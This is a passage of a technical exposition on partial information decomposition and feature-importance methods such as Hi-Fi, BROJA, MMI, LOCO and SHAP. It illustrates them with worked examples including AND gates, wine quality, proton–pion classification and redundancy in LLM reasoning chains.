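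### One segment for two features

For two features the disagreement turns out to be narrow. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, show that all nonnegative decompositions differ in a single number, the overlap $\delta$, which is the smaller of redundancy and synergy:

$$\text{Red} = \max(C,0)+\delta,\qquad \text{Syn} = \max(-C,0)+\delta,\qquad \text{Un}_i = U_i-\delta$$

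Here $U_i$ is the smaller of the information feature $i$ provides alone and the information it adds once we know the other feature. Raising $\delta$ lowers both unique parts and raises redundancy and synergy, all by the same amount. Since $\delta$ can range from zero to the smaller of $U_1$ and $U_2$, the possible decompositions form a line segment.

For AND, the segment runs from 0 to 0.311 bits:

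| Measure | Redundant | Unique to each feature | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| $I_{\text{dep}}$ | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| BROJA, $I_{\min}$ and MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 |

The measures range from Hi-Fi, which assigns no redundancy, to MMI (minimum mutual information), which defines redundancy as the smaller of the amounts of information the two features each provide alone. Van Santen and colleagues show that many of the measures in between work the same way. Each considers a set of hypothetical data distributions that match the real one in certain respects, and takes the largest co-information in the set, or zero if none is positive. A measure that requires fewer respects to match has a larger set and gives a larger redundancy.

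BROJA, named after its five inventors' initials, holds fixed only how each feature separately relates to the target. In AND, each coin always shows 1 when the output is 1, and shows 1 a third of the time when the output is 0. Two coins that always landed alike could have these same relations to the output and would be perfectly redundant, so BROJA counts all 0.311 bits as redundant. $I_{\text{dep}}$ also considers coins linked only through the output, which would share 0.082 bits. The real coins are independent, unlike those in any of these hypothetical cases, and the choice among the cases is a convention.

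Some claims hold under every nonnegative decomposition that satisfies the three equations:

- If the co-information is negative, there is synergy, and at least that much of it. AND has at least 0.189 bits.
- If it is positive, there is redundancy, and at least that much.
- The feature that provides more information alone has unique information, at least as much as the difference between the two.

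Whether the weaker feature has any unique information usually depends on the measure. The measures all agree if one feature has no information about the target on its own or adds none to the other, because the segment of possible decompositions then shrinks to a point. XOR is an example of the first case, since neither coin is informative alone, and the same distance in kilometres and miles is an example of the second.

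#### Synergy without interaction

Synergy in this sense does not imply an interaction, even when the features are independent. Van Santen and colleagues split the co-information into two parts,

$$C = C^{(2)} - I^{(3)}.$$

The first part, $C^{(2)}$, is the co-information of the most random distribution that matches the real one on every pair of the three variables. $I^{(3)}$ measures how far the real distribution departs from this one, and is never negative. For a yes/no target, if every combination of values is possible, $I^{(3)}$ is zero exactly when the log-odds of the target are additive in the two features. $I^{(3)}$ is also zero for AND, because AND is the limit of increasingly steep additive log-odds models, so its 0.189 bits of net synergy involve no interaction on the log-odds scale.

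They simulated 600 yes/no targets with additive log-odds. MMI gave a synergy of more than 1 percent of the joint information in 86 percent of the cases. In 46 percent there was no net synergy, so all of MMI's synergy was overlap. A researcher who takes synergy under MMI as evidence of interaction would usually be wrong about such data.

The split also gives the intended answer in the example where two features share one coin flip and jointly encode another. There $C^{(2)}$ is +1 bit and $I^{(3)}$ is 1 bit, although the co-information is zero. Unlike the overlap, a positive $I^{(3)}$ can be checked with a standard likelihood-ratio test. In simulations with 2,000 rows, the test's false-alarm rate was close to the nominal 5 percent, and it always detected interactions of about 0.01 bits or more.

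### Hi-Fi: the same idea with LOCO

Hi-Fi began as a method for feature importance. Marlis Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues introduced it in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, with LOCO in place of information. For a feature $j$ and a set $z$ of other features, let

$$L_z(j) = v(z\cup j)-v(z)$$

be the explained variance that $j$ adds to $z$. With no other features, this is $v(j)$. Hi-Fi searches for the set that makes $L_z(j)$ smallest and the set that makes it largest:

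$$U = \min_z L_z(j),\qquad R = v(j)-\min_z L_z(j),\qquad S = \max_z L_z(j)-v(j)$$

The unique part $U$ is the least the feature adds to the prediction, whichever other features it is combined with. The redundant part $R$ is how much of its standalone value other features can replace, and the synergistic part $S$ is how much they can increase that value. The three sum to the largest LOCO score the feature can have.

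In the exam with the OR rule, where students who did at least one of two activities get 8 points, each feature explains 9 alone and adds 6 to the other. Hi-Fi assigns each feature a unique part of 6, a redundant part of 3 and no synergy, although DIP finds an interaction surplus of 3. With only two features, Hi-Fi can't report both redundancy and synergy for a feature, because it measures only their net effect. With more features it can, since one set of partners may replace a feature while another enhances it.

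Trying every set takes too long when there are many features, so the software builds each set one feature at a time. It adds the feature that lowers (or raises) $L_z(j)$ the most, and stops when a shuffled copy of that feature would change the score about as much. The search can fail when no single feature changes the score on its own. Van Santen and colleagues give the example of a target equal to $x_1$, where $x_3$ is an independent coin flip and $x_2$ records whether $x_1$ and $x_3$ differ. Together $x_2$ and $x_3$ determine $x_1$, so $x_1$ is entirely replaceable, but neither alone gives any information about it. The search therefore stops at once and classifies the whole bit as unique, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the model needs $x_1$.

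#### The seven-feature test

Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues built a target with a known structure,

$$Y = a_1+b_1+c+d_1d_2+\text{noise},$$

and gave the model seven features: $a_2$, $a_3$, $b_2$, $b_3$, $c$, $d_1$ and $d_2$. The model never sees $a_1$ or $b_1$, only features correlated with them. Both $a_2$ and $a_3$ correlate positively with $a_1$ (0.5 and 0.3) but negatively with each other (−0.5). The $b$ features have the same correlations with $b_1$, but correlate positively with each other (0.5). The predictor was a regression on all products of up to two features.

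If all the sources have mean 0 and variance 1, the exact parts follow from the formulas:

| Feature | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_2$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.31 |
| $a_3$ | 0.09 | 0 | 0.31 |
| $b_2$ | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |
| $b_3$ | 0.003 | 0.09 | 0 |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $d_1$, $d_2$ (each) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hi-Fi recovered this pattern, labelling the $a$ features synergistic, the $b$ features redundant, $c$ purely unique and the $d$ features purely synergistic. LOCO alone undervalued the $b$ features, and standalone importance missed the synergies.

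The test also shows that the synergistic part can come from either an interaction or a correlation between features. The target contains the product $d_1d_2$, so $d_1$ and $d_2$ interact. The effects of $a_2$ and $a_3$ add up, and their synergy comes only from their negative correlation. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues note that this synergy would be zero if $a_2$ and $a_3$ were independent. The table counts the variance of $d_1d_2$ twice, once for each feature, so the parts of different features do not add up to the explained variance.

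#### Wine quality

On the wine data, Hi-Fi assigned the largest unique part to density and the largest synergy to density and residual sugar. The most redundant features were density, chlorides and volatile acidity, and LOCO undervalued all three.

DIP gave similar results for sugar and density, with sugar gaining most of its importance from cooperation, largely through dependence. This is expected because the Hi-Fi analysis used a linear regression without interaction terms, so all the synergy it can find comes from dependence. In the linear regression from the previous section, sugar explained 0.1 percent of the variance alone and an additional 2.6 percent when added to density. For this pair alone, sugar has a unique part of 0.1 percent and a synergistic part of 2.5 percent.

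The two analyses differ more on citric acidity. In the DIP analysis, which used boosting machines, citric acidity was a strong but replaceable predictor that overlapped most with volatile acidity, density and chlorides. Those are Hi-Fi's three most redundant features, but citric acidity is not among them. This may be because citric acidity has a curved relationship with quality, which a straight line would largely miss. Hi-Fi's labels, like LOCO scores, depend on the model used.

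#### Telling protons from pions

Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues also used six detector signals to tell protons from pions, which are much lighter, in a set of 4.75 million simulated particles from an electron–proton collision experiment. Velocity had a large unique part, and it was synergistic with momentum and redundant with the scattering angle. Momentum had a small unique part and mattered mainly through its synergy with velocity. The angle and the signals from the inner and outer detectors had low LOCO scores because velocity and momentum could largely replace them. The number of light particles emitted hardly mattered.

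The physics supports the main result, because velocity and momentum together determine a particle's mass. In units where the speed of light is 1,

$$m = p\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta^2}}{\beta},$$

where $p$ is the momentum and $\beta$ the velocity. But the synergy does not show that the two features interact. A linear regression gave similar results, and the formula is additive on a logarithmic scale. Fast particles tend to have high momentum, while at any given momentum the heavier proton is slower. The two features therefore rise together but point to different particles, much like sugar and density in wine.

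Hi-Fi and DIP complement each other. Hi-Fi separates redundancy from synergy and identifies the partner features, but its synergy mixes interaction with dependence. DIP separates those two, although redundancy and suppression can cancel out in its dependence term.

#### Hi-Fi and the decomposition of information

Replacing $v$ with mutual information gives the information version of Hi-Fi, the zero-overlap end of the segment. With three or more features, its numbers usually do not belong to a single decomposition. Van Santen and colleagues generated random distributions of several kinds and checked whether any nonnegative decomposition had zero overlap wherever Hi-Fi assumes it. No such decomposition existed in 21 to 79 percent of the three-feature cases and 51 to 100 percent of the four-feature cases. The numbers are still useful as limits, because $U$ is the largest amount of unique information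 that any nonnegative decomposition allows the feature, and $R$ and $S$ are lower limits on its redundancy and synergy with the partners that the search found.

MMI has the opposite bias, which matters when an analyst compares one feature with all the others merged into one. The merged group usually provides more information than the single feature, and MMI then always sets the feature's unique information to zero and counts everything the feature adds to the group as synergy. Van Santen and colleagues point to a study of symptom networks that used MMI this way and found almost no unique information.

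### Estimating the parts from data

The AND figures come from known probabilities. With real data, an analyst has to estimate them, and simply counting how often each combination occurs gives a biased result. For a target and two features with $L$ levels each and $N$ rows, the bias of the co-information is about

$$-\frac{(L-1)^3}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

With 2,000 rows and 10 levels, this is about −0.26 bits, so completely unrelated variables would seem to have more net synergy than AND. With 4 levels, it is about −0.01. For continuous features, coarse bins discard information, while fine bins create false synergy. Binning can also produce a three-way term that the original variables lack.

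If the features and the target are jointly normal, no binning is necessary. For this case Van Santen and colleagues give a closed formula, which is equivalent to

$$C = \frac12\log_2\frac{1-s_{12}}{(1-s_1)(1-s_2)},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of the target's variance that a linear regression explains with each feature alone, and $s_{12}$ is the share it explains with both. If we treat the wine variables as normal, the shares given earlier for density and sugar yield a co-information of −0.020 bits. Sugar alone provides only 0.0006 bits, so the overlap can be at most that large and the choice of measure hardly matters. In this setting BROJA, $I_{\min}$ and MMI always agree, $I^{(3)}$ is zero, and all net synergy is suppression. A formula that assumes normality can therefore never detect an interaction.

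Another way to estimate the information is to train a classifier on each set of features and measure the drop in log loss. An imperfect classifier underestimates the information, and the errors for different sets do not cancel when we subtract one estimate from another. As with DIP, a weak joint model makes the features look redundant, and a weak single-feature model makes them look synergistic.

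Even when the probabilities are known, software can compute BROJA inaccurately. The measure requires numerical optimisation, and Van Santen and colleagues found that the version in the Python package *dit* often stopped too early. In three sets of random distributions, it missed the correct value by more than 0.001 bits in 24, 26 and 65 percent of cases, and by as much as 0.21 bits. They recommend reporting the co-information, the test of $I^{(3)}$ and the largest possible overlap, so that readers can see how much a result depends on the choice of measure.

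### Uses on machine-learning models

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, list applications to fairness, to models that combine images and text, and to image generators. Their own method, SLIDER, looks for repetition in the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before answering. The two "features" are the current step and all the earlier ones, and the target is the final answer. SLIDER converts each text into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), sorts the embeddings into discrete groups and estimates the four parts with BROJA's definition. A step counts as repetitive if the index

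$$\text{Red}-\eta\,\max(\text{Un},\text{Syn}),\qquad \eta\ge1,$$

is positive, where Un is the unique information in the current step.

On a benchmark with labelled redundant steps, the index was more than 10 points more accurate at identifying them than methods based on embedding similarity or information gain. For three models solving school mathematics problems, a score for the whole chain of reasoning correlated with its length at 0.73 to 0.95. Part of this correlation may be built in, because the score counts repetitive steps and a longer chain has more steps to count. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on sets of reasoning chains with different average scores. Models trained on more repetitive chains reasoned less efficiently (a correlation of −0.97) but performed about as well on the task.

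The choice of BROJA affects only half of the index. Redundancy minus synergy equals the co-information under any decomposition, so a positive index always implies net redundancy. Whether redundancy also exceeds the unique part can depend on the measure, because a measure that finds more redundancy leaves less unique information. The method's accuracy on labelled steps is therefore better evidence for it than the size of any of the four parts.

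## Five small examples measured by every method

The measures in the earlier sections often disagree on real data, where a difference can come from the measure, the fitted model or the sample. Examples with two binary features leave only the measure. We know every probability, we can use the true function as the model, and anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. The five examples are:

1. The sum: two independent fair coins take the values 1 and −1, and $Y = x_1+x_2$.
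2. The product: the same coins, with $Y = x_1x_2$.
3. AND: two independent fair bits take the values 0 and 1, and $Y$ is 1 only if both are 1.
4. The duplicates: $x_1$, $x_2$ and $Y$ are all the same fair coin with values 1 and −1, and the model predicts $(x_1+x_2)/2$.
5. The review session: König and colleagues predict exam points from whether a student did the homework ($X_1$) and attended the review session ($X_2$). The rule is $Y = 4X_1+2X_2$. Half of the students did each, but those who did the homework tend to skip the session, so the two answers agree for only 25 percent of students.

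### The arithmetic

With only two features, the joint partial dependence is the model minus its average, and a feature's marginal SHAP value is its centred partial dependence plus half of the interaction. The synergy ratio of Ittner and colleagues is undefined for an additive model and counts as 0 here.

In the sum, the two single-feature curves add up to the whole function, so $H^2$ is 0. The SHAP vectors are $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are at right angles, so independence is 1. Each coin explains a variance of 1 and the two together explain 2, so the cooperative impact is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The target is −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, an entropy of 1.5 bits. Knowing one coin leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so each coin provides 0.5 bits. The pair provides all 1.5 bits, so the co-information is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5.

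For the product, both single-feature curves are flat, so $H^2$ is 1. Each feature's SHAP value is $x_1x_2/2$, which is also the interaction value, so synergy is 1. Neither coin predicts the output alone, but the two together determine it, so the cooperative impact is 1 and the co-information is −1.

For AND, the average is ¼. Each single-feature curve takes the values ±¼, and so does the interaction. Over the four combinations, the squared interactions add up to 4/16 and the squared joint effects to 12/16, so $H^2$ is 1/3. Each SHAP value is the sum of ±¼ from the feature itself and ±⅛ from the interaction. Its average square is 1/16 + 1/64 = 5/64, of which the interaction contributes 1/64. Synergy is therefore 1/5 = 0.2, and independence is 0.8. Each bit explains 1/16 and the pair explains 3/16, so the impact is 3/16 − 2/16 = 1/16. The co-information is −0.189, as in the previous section.

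For the duplicates, the model is additive, so $H^2$ is 0. The SHAP vectors $x_1/2$ and $x_2/2$ are identical, so redundancy is 1. Each copy explains the full variance of 1, as does the pair, so the impact is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Co-information makes the same comparison in bits but with the opposite sign, which gives +1.

The review session's rule is also additive, so $H^2$ is 0. The SHAP values are ±2 for homework and ±1 for attendance, and their correlation is −0.5. Redundancy is the squared correlation, 0.25, which leaves an independence of 0.75. Homework alone explains 2.25, attendance alone explains 0 and the two together explain 3, so the impact is +0.75. Each of the four possible scores, 0, 2, 4 and 6, corresponds to one combination of answers. Each answer therefore provides 1 bit and the pair provides 1.811 bits, so the co-information is +0.189.

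| Example | $H^2$ | S-R-I | Cooperative impact | Variance of the target | Co-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | independence 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Product | 1 | synergy 1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1/3 | synergy 0.2, independence 0.8 | +1/16 | 3/16 | −0.189 |
| Duplicates | 0 | redundancy 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| Review session | 0 | redundancy 0.25, independence 0.75 | +0.75 | 3 | +0.189 |

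Co-information, in the last column, has the opposite sign convention from the cooperative impact, so a positive value means net redundancy rather than a gain from using both features.

In the first three examples, the features are independent, so the impact divided by the variance of the target equals $H^2$, and both are the interaction's share of the variance. The synergy ratio for AND is lower, 0.2 instead of 1/3, because SHAP gives each feature only half of the interaction, and halving the interaction cuts its variance to a quarter.

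### Why H is the same for the sum and the duplicates

Removing a coin from the sum loses half of the explained variance, while removing a duplicate loses nothing. But the two functions differ only by a factor of two, so $H^2$, which does not depend on scale, is the same for both. The duplicates are redundant because $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, which is a property of the data rather than the model.

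For the duplicates, $H^2$ is 0 for every model that fits the data exactly, whatever it predicts for the combinations that never occur. For example, a model that predicts the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is right on every row. It has an interaction, because raising $x_1$ from −1 to 1 changes the prediction only if $x_2$ is 1. But its single-feature curves, once centred, are ±½ each and add up to the joint effect of ±1 on the two rows that occur, so $H^2$ is 0. An earlier example with duplicated features gave values of $H^2$ from 0 to above 1, but those features had three values each. $H^2$ does not measure redundancy in either example.

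### Why information finds synergy in a sum

The co-information of the sum is −0.5 because the total doesn't always determine the value of each coin. A total of 0 can mean that $x_1$ was 1 and $x_2$ was −1, or the reverse, but someone who also knows $x_1$ can infer $x_2$. Knowing one coin thus makes the total more informative about the other, which counts as synergy.

Changing the target to $x_1+2x_2$ removes the synergy. Its four values are all different, so each coin provides 1 bit, the pair provides 2 and the co-information is 0. The other three measures do not change. A weight of 1.01 instead of 2 would have the same effect if the target had no noise. A little noise would hide the difference between the values −0.01 and 0.01, and the co-information would return to about −0.5. Because co-information is so sensitive to tiny changes in the weights, it is a poor guide to how two effects combine.

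The results also depend on which decomposition of information is used. For the sum, where the effects of two independent coins add, van Santen and colleagues report that Hi-Fi gives no redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, while BROJA gives 0.5 bits of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. For the review session, Hi-Fi and BROJA both give 0.189 bits of redundancy and no synergy, because the score determines both answers, while MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy and 0.811 bits of synergy. For the product and the duplicates, all the decompositions give the same results.

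### Why the review session divides the measures

Attendance adds two points to every student's score, yet students who attended and students who did not both average 3. Those who attended mostly skipped the homework, which on average lowered their scores by as much as attending raised them. Attendance alone therefore explains none of the variance. Among students who did the homework, and among those who did not, attenders score two points higher.

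S-R-I gives a redundancy of 0.25 because it squares the correlation between the contributions, as it did in Model A's towns. If the two answers agreed for 75 percent of students instead, the redundancy and the co-information would stay the same, but the cooperative impact would be −3.25.

The co-information is positive for a different reason. Those who attended score 2 or 6 and the rest score 0 or 4, so attendance provides a full bit of information about the score, even though the average is the same for both groups. Homework also provides a full bit, and the information from the two overlaps by 0.189 bits because attendance and homework are correlated.

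As with Model A's prices, a large random component would remove this disagreement. For normally distributed noise with a large variance $\sigma^2$,

$$I(Y;X_S)\approx\frac{v(S)}{2\sigma^2\ln 2},$$

so the co-information becomes roughly the cooperative impact with its sign reversed, divided by $2\sigma^2\ln 2$. With a noise variance of 100, it would be about −0.005 bits, a small net synergy. Real exam scores are somewhere between these extremes, so the sign could go either way.

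Switching S-R-I to conditional SHAP changes the answer again. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, derive the interaction terms of a linear function $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ for normally distributed features. The marginal term is zero. The conditional term, for features with equal variances and correlation $\rho$, is

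$$f_{12} = -\rho\,\big(\beta_2\bar x_1+\beta_1\bar x_2\big),$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature minus its mean. The formula also holds for two binary features, since the average of one given the other is always a linear function. In the review session it gives $\bar X_1+2\bar X_2$:

| | Attended | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Did the homework | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Did not do the homework | +0.5 | −1.5 |

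This "interaction" is additive, since attending adds 2 in both rows. It measures how the correlation distorts the single-feature averages. The conditional SHAP vector for attendance consists entirely of this interaction, so S-R-I gives attendance a synergy of 1 with homework. The orthogonality correction does not help, because the vector is already at right angles to the main effect of homework and attendance has no main effect. Changing only the SHAP variant would move attendance from 25 percent redundant to completely synergistic.

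### Suppressors

Attendance is a suppressor, a feature that predicts little or nothing alone but improves prediction once a feature statistically dependent on it is known. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes the standard example, which is simpler: a signal $s$ and a disturbance $d$, with $x_1 = s+d$ and $x_2 = d$. The difference $x_1-x_2$ recovers the signal exactly, so a linear model gives the two features weights of equal size, although $x_2$ contains only the disturbance.

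If $s$ and $d$ are independent coins with values 1 and −1, $x_1$ explains half of the variance of $s$, $x_2$ explains none and together they explain all of it. The impact is +0.5, $H^2$ is 0 and the S-R-I redundancy is 0.5. These results resemble those for the review session, but the co-information is −0.5 because $x_2$ is independent of the signal and so has no information about it to duplicate.

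Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical version. A patient has diabetes with a probability of 15 percent and eats breakfast before a blood test, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+\text{noise},$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast (on average 60), $Y$ is 1 for diabetes and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. Suppose the reading is 129. After an average breakfast, we would expect 109 without diabetes and 149 with it. The reading is exactly halfway, so the probability of diabetes stays at 15 percent. After a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate the probability is 99 percent, and after one with 100 units it is 0.03 percent, because the breakfast then explains the high reading.

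Glucose and carbohydrate do not interact on the log-odds scale. Each extra point of glucose raises the log-odds by 0.4, and each extra unit of carbohydrate lowers them by 0.16, whatever the other value is. An accurate model must use carbohydrate this way, and its Shapley values correctly show that carbohydrate lowers the prediction. This does not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

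### Dropping a feature

A feature's LOCO score is the explained variance lost when the model is retrained without it, so it can be used to decide whether to drop the feature. Dropping either coin loses half of the explained variance in the sum, all of it in the product, and two thirds in AND. Dropping one duplicate loses nothing. In the review session, dropping attendance loses a quarter, while dropping homework loses everything, because attendance alone explains nothing. Judging by the S-R-I redundancy of 0.25, attendance should have been able to partly replace homework. $H^2$ is 0 for three of these examples, although the loss in them ranges from none to all of the explained variance.

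*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) notes that LOCO is non-zero only for features that are associated with the target given the others. Both duplicates therefore score zero, but removing both at once would lose the whole signal. The safe procedure is to remove one and then recompute. The zero scores also depend on retraining the model without the removed feature. The original model, with $x_2$ fixed at its average, would predict $x_1/2$ and lose a quarter of the explained variance.

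One feature can replace another without the reverse being true. Du and colleagues consider features $X_2=U$ and $X_1=U^2$, where $U$ is symmetric around zero, and a target $\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2$. Since $X_2$ determines $X_1$, the LOCO score of $X_1$ is always zero. The score of $X_2$ is $\beta_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(U)$, because $X_1$ does not reveal the sign of $U$. S-R-I with marginal SHAP would miss that $X_2$ can replace $X_1$. Since $U$ and $U^2$ are uncorrelated, the redundancy would be 0 and $X_1$ would appear independent.

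The loss function should match how the model will be used. In the review session example, dropping homework loses all the explained variance but only 0.811 of the 1.811 bits of information, because attendance still narrows the possible scores to two. Explained variance is the right measure if the school needs a predicted average, and information is the right one if it needs a probability for each score.

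### Reading effects separately

Whether a user can explain a model one feature at a time depends only on whether the model is additive. H or another test of non-additivity is therefore the right tool, and redundancy in the data is irrelevant. With more than two features, $H_j$ is safer than the pairwise statistic.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes the same point about SHAP plots. The plot of a feature's SHAP values shows how the prediction changes with that feature only if the model is additive, which is unrealistic to expect according to the paper. AND is not additive. When $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is +⅛, although switching $x_1$ off would leave the prediction at 0. When both bits are 1, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is +⅜, although switching it off would lower the prediction by 1.

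For the sum, the duplicates and the review session, marginal SHAP values show each feature's effect separately. In the review session example, attending always counts +1 and not attending −1, a difference of two points. Conditional SHAP gives attendance 0.75 for a student who did the homework and 0.25 for one who did not, although the rule gives both the same two points for attending. Conditional values are therefore unsuitable for reading effects separately.

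The even split between the duplicates describes only this model, since one that used only $x_1$ would make the same predictions.

### Finding a mechanism

These measures are not enough to determine how the features produce the target. In both the review session and breakfast examples, one feature explains nothing by itself, the pair explains more than the sum of what each feature explains alone, and the effects are additive on a suitable scale. But attending the session adds two points, while breakfast has no effect on whether a patient has diabetes.

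Martin and Haufe argue that only causal knowledge can separate such cases. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes, and learning its value creates an association between those causes. Their modified Shapley value replaces "given that the glucose is 129" with "if someone set the glucose to 129". Setting the glucose from outside gives no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrate gets a score of zero. To compute this, the analyst has to supply the causal diagram, which is often what the scientist hopes to learn.

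Scoring each feature alone would also remove the breakfast effect, but it would make the worse error of giving zero to both coins in the product and to attendance in the review session. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents an R package for feature importance, likewise warns that importance does not imply a causal effect on the target.

Van Santen and colleagues say that a claim about mechanism requires, beyond the data, no hidden common causes or selection, a causal order, and a scale on which to define "no interaction". AND shows why the scale matters. On the probability scale, the best additive predictor leaves a variance of 1/16 unexplained, a third of the total. On the log-odds scale, AND has no interaction, as the previous section explained. It also matters where the noise enters. If noise affects the weighted sum of the inputs before the threshold, the log-odds remain additive. If it instead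 flips the output 10 percent of the time, the same gate has a three-way term of 0.077 bits.

The decomposition by König and colleagues and the test for a three-way term still help narrow down which mechanisms fit the data. For instance, they rule out a purely additive rule for the product. They can't show that the review session raises scores while the breakfast has no effect on diabetes, but an experiment could. Students sent to the session at random would score two points higher on average, and patients given a random breakfast would have diabetes just as often as before.
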